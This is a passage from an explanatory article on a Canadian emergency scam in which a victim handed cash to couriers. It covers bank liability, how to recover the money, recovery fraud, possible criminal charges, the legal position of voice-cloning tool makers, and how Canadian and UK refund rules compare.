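The bank could have noticed the scam even if she suspected nothing. A teller might reasonably have seen nothing odd in the first withdrawal, since $6,000 in cash could have been for a used car or a new roof. The second was more unusual because she was borrowing another large sum in cash. A teller who could see both transactions had good reason to ask about them, and to mention that scammers who have collected bail money often ask for more to settle a supposed lawsuit. It is not known whether anyone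 did.

McCaw's call to Mike may have saved her from a third demand. Foran's article advises people to ring the relative if they are in doubt. Because McCaw had no doubts when she rang, and neither did Del Mastro or Young, a more useful rule is to speak to the relative on their own number before paying anything, however convincing the voice seems.

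## Recovering the money and who is legally responsible

By the time McCaw learned that her brother was safe, a courier had collected both payments. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre advises victims to contact their bank immediately and report the fraud to local police and the centre. The Competition Bureau's *Fraud Prevention Month to bring hidden crime into the spotlight* (2026) lists a toll-free number, 1-888-495-8501, and an online service, Report Cybercrime and Fraud. The bureau asks people to report fraud even if they lost nothing.

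The bank can't recall cash, but it can secure the accounts if the victim gave the callers any card or account details. The victim can ask the bank to keep the branch's video and the teller's notes.

Other evidence can disappear within weeks, because many doorbell cameras delete old footage. The victim should save the call log, any messages, the withdrawal slips and anything that shows the courier or the car, and write down what each caller said. Even if the number was fake, the call log shows when the call came in, and police can use that to get a court order for the phone company's records of it. A voicemail would be even more useful, because it might be the only recording of the voice.

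### Why cash and borrowed money are hard to get back

With an electronic transfer, the victim's bank knows which account received the money and can ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left. Fraudsters usually empty the account quickly, so the money may be gone even if the victim calls promptly. Police can still look for the account holder.

Cash is hard to trace. Banks don't normally record the serial numbers of the notes they give customers, so police who found $6,000 in a courier's car would have trouble proving that it was McCaw's. Under an old common-law rule, a shop that accepts stolen banknotes in good faith can keep them.

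McCaw could sue the people who took her money, since Ontario's Small Claims Court hears claims of up to $50,000. But she would have to identify them, and they would need to have money or assets left to pay her.

She also owes her bank $6,250. Because the bank lent her the money, she would normally have to repay it even though strangers tricked her into borrowing it. Interest on a line of credit usually starts on the day of the withdrawal. Her rate isn't public, but at an example rate of 8% a year, the interest would be about $500 a year until she started repaying the loan. Paying $200 a month would clear the debt in about three years, with roughly $780 in interest. She can ask the bank to waive the interest or write off the loan, but it has no general duty to agree.

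### A partial recovery in Toronto

Victims sometimes get money back. Toronto Police's *Money Returned in Grandparent Scam* (2023) describes an 87-year-old woman in a long-term care centre who got a call on January 28, 2022, from a "Constable Henderson". He said her grandson had been arrested with drugs in his car. She collected $10,000 from two bank branches and gave it to a "court courier" in the lobby. The caller had told her to use a password with the courier, which probably made the handover seem more official.

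Three days later the caller wanted another $11,000. This time she contacted her grandson, and he called the police. Detective Constable Ella Bhardwaj, who was already investigating similar cases, went to the centre with plainclothes officers, and they arrested the man after he took a fake package of money.

A year later he admitted guilt and agreed to return $5,000, so the woman got back half of what she had lost. Police caught him only because he came back for more money. Anyone who discovers the fraud while the callers still expect a payment should call the police before confronting them. As far as is known, McCaw had no such opportunity, because she discovered the fraud after the second collection and mentions no third demand.

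A judge who sentences someone for fraud must consider ordering repayment, and the victim can enforce an unpaid order like a civil judgment. But the victim may still recover very little if the order is against a courier with no savings.

### Recovery fraud

Victims may later face recovery fraud, in which someone posing as a police officer, bank employee or recovery specialist promises to get their money back but asks for a fee, tax or deposit first. Some fraudsters pretend to be from the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre.

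Canadians reported losing about $25.9 million to recovery fraud in 2025 and $13.7 million in the first half of 2026, slightly more than half the 2025 total. Reported losses to emergency scams in 2025 were probably below $5.7 million, so recovery fraud appears to cost Canadians more than four times as much. The centre doesn't say which frauds these victims fell for first. Many probably lost money to fake investments, which cause larger reported losses than any other type of fraud.

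The people who run an emergency scam know how much the victim paid and when, and could use or sell that information. In McCaw's case, anyone could also learn it from the news. A caller who knows these details therefore hasn't proved who he is.

The centre advises people never to pay anyone upfront to recover lost money. But a genuine lawyer may ask for a deposit, so a victim who wants legal help should choose the lawyer herself and check the name in the Law Society of Ontario's directory.

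### The callers and the couriers

Section 380 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to deprive someone of money by deceit, falsehood or other fraudulent means. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the amount is over $5,000 and two years otherwise. Each of McCaw's payments was over $5,000.

Identity fraud, under section 403, carries up to 10 years in prison. It covers anyone who fraudulently pretends to be another person, living or dead, to gain an advantage or obtain property. The man who said he was Mike could face this charge, and prosecutors would not have to prove that he used a voice clone. Even if he only guessed the name, he was arguably pretending to be McCaw's brother once he played along. The fake lawyer in the Hampstead case, who used a real lawyer's name, could face the same charge. A caller who invents a lawyer probably could not, but he would still be guilty of fraud.

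Cloning a voice might lead to a further charge of identity theft under section 402.2 of the Criminal Code. The offence includes obtaining or possessing someone's identity information in order to commit fraud, and the maximum sentence is five years. The Code lists a "voice print" as identity information, but no Canadian court seems to have decided whether ten seconds of speech from a holiday video would count as one. The list also includes a person's name, which prosecutors might find easier to rely on.

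A courier is guilty of fraud only if he knew about the scam, or suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out (wilful blindness). A rideshare driver who picks up one sealed package may well know nothing about the scam, but that is harder to believe of someone who spends a week collecting envelopes from elderly people under a false name. Sentences can be far below the maximum. In the recent Saskatchewan case, the sentence was 212 days after credit for time served.

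Ottawa also plans a Financial Crimes Agency with a proposed budget of $352.7 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne highlights Spring Economic Update measures to fight financial crimes* (2026). Mondaq's *Competition, crypto and crime* (2026) reports that the agency's staff would include asset recovery experts. But the agency is meant for complex cases, so it would probably investigate a $12,250 loss only as part of a much larger scheme.

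### The makers of cloning tools

Canada has no law specifically for voice-cloning tools. The closest is PIPEDA, the federal privacy law, which requires companies to get consent before they collect or use personal information in their business. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal information, so a service that copied Mike's voice for a stranger who had merely ticked a box might have broken this law. But the privacy commissioner can't fine a company for failing to get consent, and the law protects Mike's control over his recording but doesn't protect his sister's savings.

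The maker of a voice-cloning tool can be prosecuted if it sets out to help fraudsters, but not just for selling software that some customers misuse. McCaw could try to sue the maker for negligence if she could show that the caller used a cloned voice and which tool produced it. No Canadian court seems to have held the maker of such a tool liable for a scam call.

A federal AI bill from June 2026 is unlikely to do much to change this. The measures highlighted in Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) concern harmful chatbot content and how chatbots should respond to users in crisis.

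Some other places already regulate voice cloning. Since July 2024, Tennessee's ELVIS Act has let people sue anyone who offers a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. The maker of a general cloning service could argue that its main purpose is legitimate, such as narrating audiobooks. Since January 2023, China has required companies that offer voice-cloning tools to verify their users' identities and to prompt anyone who edits another person's voice to get that person's consent.

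A prompt is easy to ignore, and neither law would do much against a caller abroad who runs a downloaded model on his own computer. The callers in the Huangshi grandparent scam, for example, were outside China.

### The bank

McCaw would have been better protected if someone had stolen her credit card. According to DLA Piper's *Canada proposes new anti-fraud regulations for banks* (2026), federal law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised credit card transactions to $50, and a code of practice protects debit card users from losses beyond their control. The Government of Canada's *National Anti-Fraud Strategy Discussion Paper* adds that grossly negligent customers can lose this protection, and that it does not cover other account transactions, such as wire transfers.

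But McCaw asked for the money herself, and a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions. The UK Supreme Court applied this principle strictly in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), in which fraudsters had tricked a couple into sending £700,000 abroad. It held that a bank has no general duty to refuse a payment the customer has clearly authorised. Canadian courts don't have to follow that judgment, but they start from a similar principle.

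McCaw could still argue that her bank was negligent because staff ignored obvious signs of fraud. She can also complain to the bank and then to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments, which is free to use and can recommend compensation. *Think Consumers* (2026), a Consumers Council of Canada report, gave the ombudsman a B+, the best grade among the federal complaint bodies that the council's experts assessed.

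Parliament has added new fraud rules to the Bank Act, but they are not yet in force. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), which received royal assent on March 26, defines consumer-targeted fraud to include transactions that a customer authorised "as a result of coercion or deception". That appears to cover withdrawals like McCaw's. Banks will have to train their staff and set criteria for suspending suspicious transactions and for deciding whether a victim gets a remedy. The law doesn't require that remedy to be a refund.

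The government published draft regulations on June 27 and plans to bring them into force on July 1, 2027. The comment period ended on July 27, about three days before McCaw's call. DLA Piper notes that the draft doesn't make reimbursement mandatory. The draft would require banks to get a customer's express consent before enabling electronic transfers, but this would not affect someone who asks a teller for cash.

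Under the new rules, customers will be able to lower their own withdrawal limits, which could slow down a scam. But once a bank has verified a customer's identity, it must change the limit without delay. A frightened customer who shows identification at a branch could have the limit raised again within minutes, unless the bank treats her request as suspicious. The rule also covers only deposit accounts, not the line of credit McCaw used for her second payment.

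Banks will have to report each fraud to the federal financial consumer regulator and say whether they delayed the transaction and how much they repaid. The first reports are due in May 2029, and the summary for the finance minister will be confidential. In *Third reading of Bill C-15*, Senator Danièle Henkel argued that publishing the figures would push banks to compete on preventing fraud. The advocacy group Democracy Watch considers the new consumer protections weak, according to Global News' *‘It hurts’: Retired B.C. couple out $17K after TD banking nightmare* (2026).

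A broader anti-fraud law may follow. The discussion paper suggests that banks, telecom companies and digital platforms could have to repay customers for losses linked to the companies' failure to meet their legal duties. The public consultation ran from March 30 to April 28, 2026, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *National Anti-Fraud Strategy* (2026). The paper also suggests making telecom companies block or flag calls that falsely display the number of a business, government body or police force, but it doesn't mention calls that falsely display a relative's number.

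The federal budget of November 5 proposed legislation along these lines. Collins (2026), in *Budget 2026*, wrote that the telecom regulator "will soon have the authority" to require fraud prevention measures. This may take longer than Collins suggests, because Quintet (2026), in *Canada Budget 2026*, reports that the government will consult again before introducing the legislation and expects to give details in 2027. The "Financial Consumer Protection Measures" division of C-43, a budget bill now before Parliament, would amend both the Bank Act and the Criminal Code (Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1*).

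### The British refund rule

In October 2024, the United Kingdom began requiring banks to refund some payments that victims authorised themselves. If a fraudster tricks someone into sending money from one UK account to another through the main bank-transfer systems, the bank must repay up to £85,000 unless the customer was grossly negligent. Henkel, who wants Canada to act as well, points out that the bank has the burden of proof. The sending and receiving banks split the cost of the refund.

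The British rule would not have repaid McCaw, because it doesn't cover cash given to a courier. It also doesn't cover transfers to accounts abroad.

| How the money leaves | Canada today | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the customer's credit card | The customer owes at most $50 | The bank must normally refund |
| A thief makes a transfer from the customer's account | No federal refund rule | The bank must normally refund |
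| A scammer tricks the customer into making a transfer | No federal refund rule | The bank must refund domestic transfers up to £85,000, with exceptions |
| A scammer tricks the customer into handing over cash | No federal refund rule | No refund rule |

### Should banks pay?

The main argument for refunds is that banks can do more than their customers to prevent fraud, and will invest more in prevention if they bear the losses. A loss equal to years of one person's savings is also small for a bank, which can spread it over millions of customers. Henkel adds that victims now face obscure internal policies that differ between banks.

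Her evidence is less convincing. She says that British claims for this kind of fraud fell by about 15% in the months after the new rule took effect, but a change over a few months could have other causes. She also says that Canadians lost more than $200 million through e-transfers and money transfers in 2024, compared with about $30 million through credit cards, and concludes that legal protection keeps losses down. But fraudsters may prefer transfers because they are harder to reverse.

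Her third example is Australia, where reports of fraud fell by about 18% and losses by nearly 26% between 2023 and 2024. She links the declines to the Scam-Safe Accord, but that is an industry agreement on prevention and doesn't require refunds. If the accord did cause the declines, banks can reduce fraud without being required to repay every victim.

One argument against refunds is that the bank did what its customer asked, and other customers would pay for the loss through higher fees. Expecting a refund might also make some people less careful, though this objection is weak in a case like McCaw's, because someone who thinks her brother is about to spend the night in jail is unlikely to be thinking about whether her bank will cover the loss. A more serious concern is that banks would refuse or delay more genuine payments, especially those of older customers.

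The Canadian Bankers Association says more than 65% of reported scams start on telecom networks or digital platforms. On this view, it would be unfair to make banks pay for frauds that other companies could have stopped earlier. McCaw's scam began with a phone call, so her phone company might have been able to help. But her bank could have asked about the money at both withdrawals, which a phone company would not have known about.

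False claims would be a particular problem with cash, because a customer could withdraw $10,000, give it to a friend and tell the bank that a courier had taken it. The bank can see which account received a transfer, and under the British rule the receiving bank pays half the refund, but a cash payment involves no second bank to share the cost. If Canada guaranteed refunds only for transfers, however, banks would have more reason to scrutinise transfers than cash withdrawals, and scammers might ask for cash more often.

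Under the approach in the discussion paper, a company would pay only if it had failed in its duties. This would reduce the incentive to make false claims and could cover cash losses, but it would be slower and less certain for victims, who might have to argue about what the bank should have noticed. McCaw would have a better case for the second, more unusual withdrawal than for the first, but her claim would probably depend on what she and the teller said to each other.
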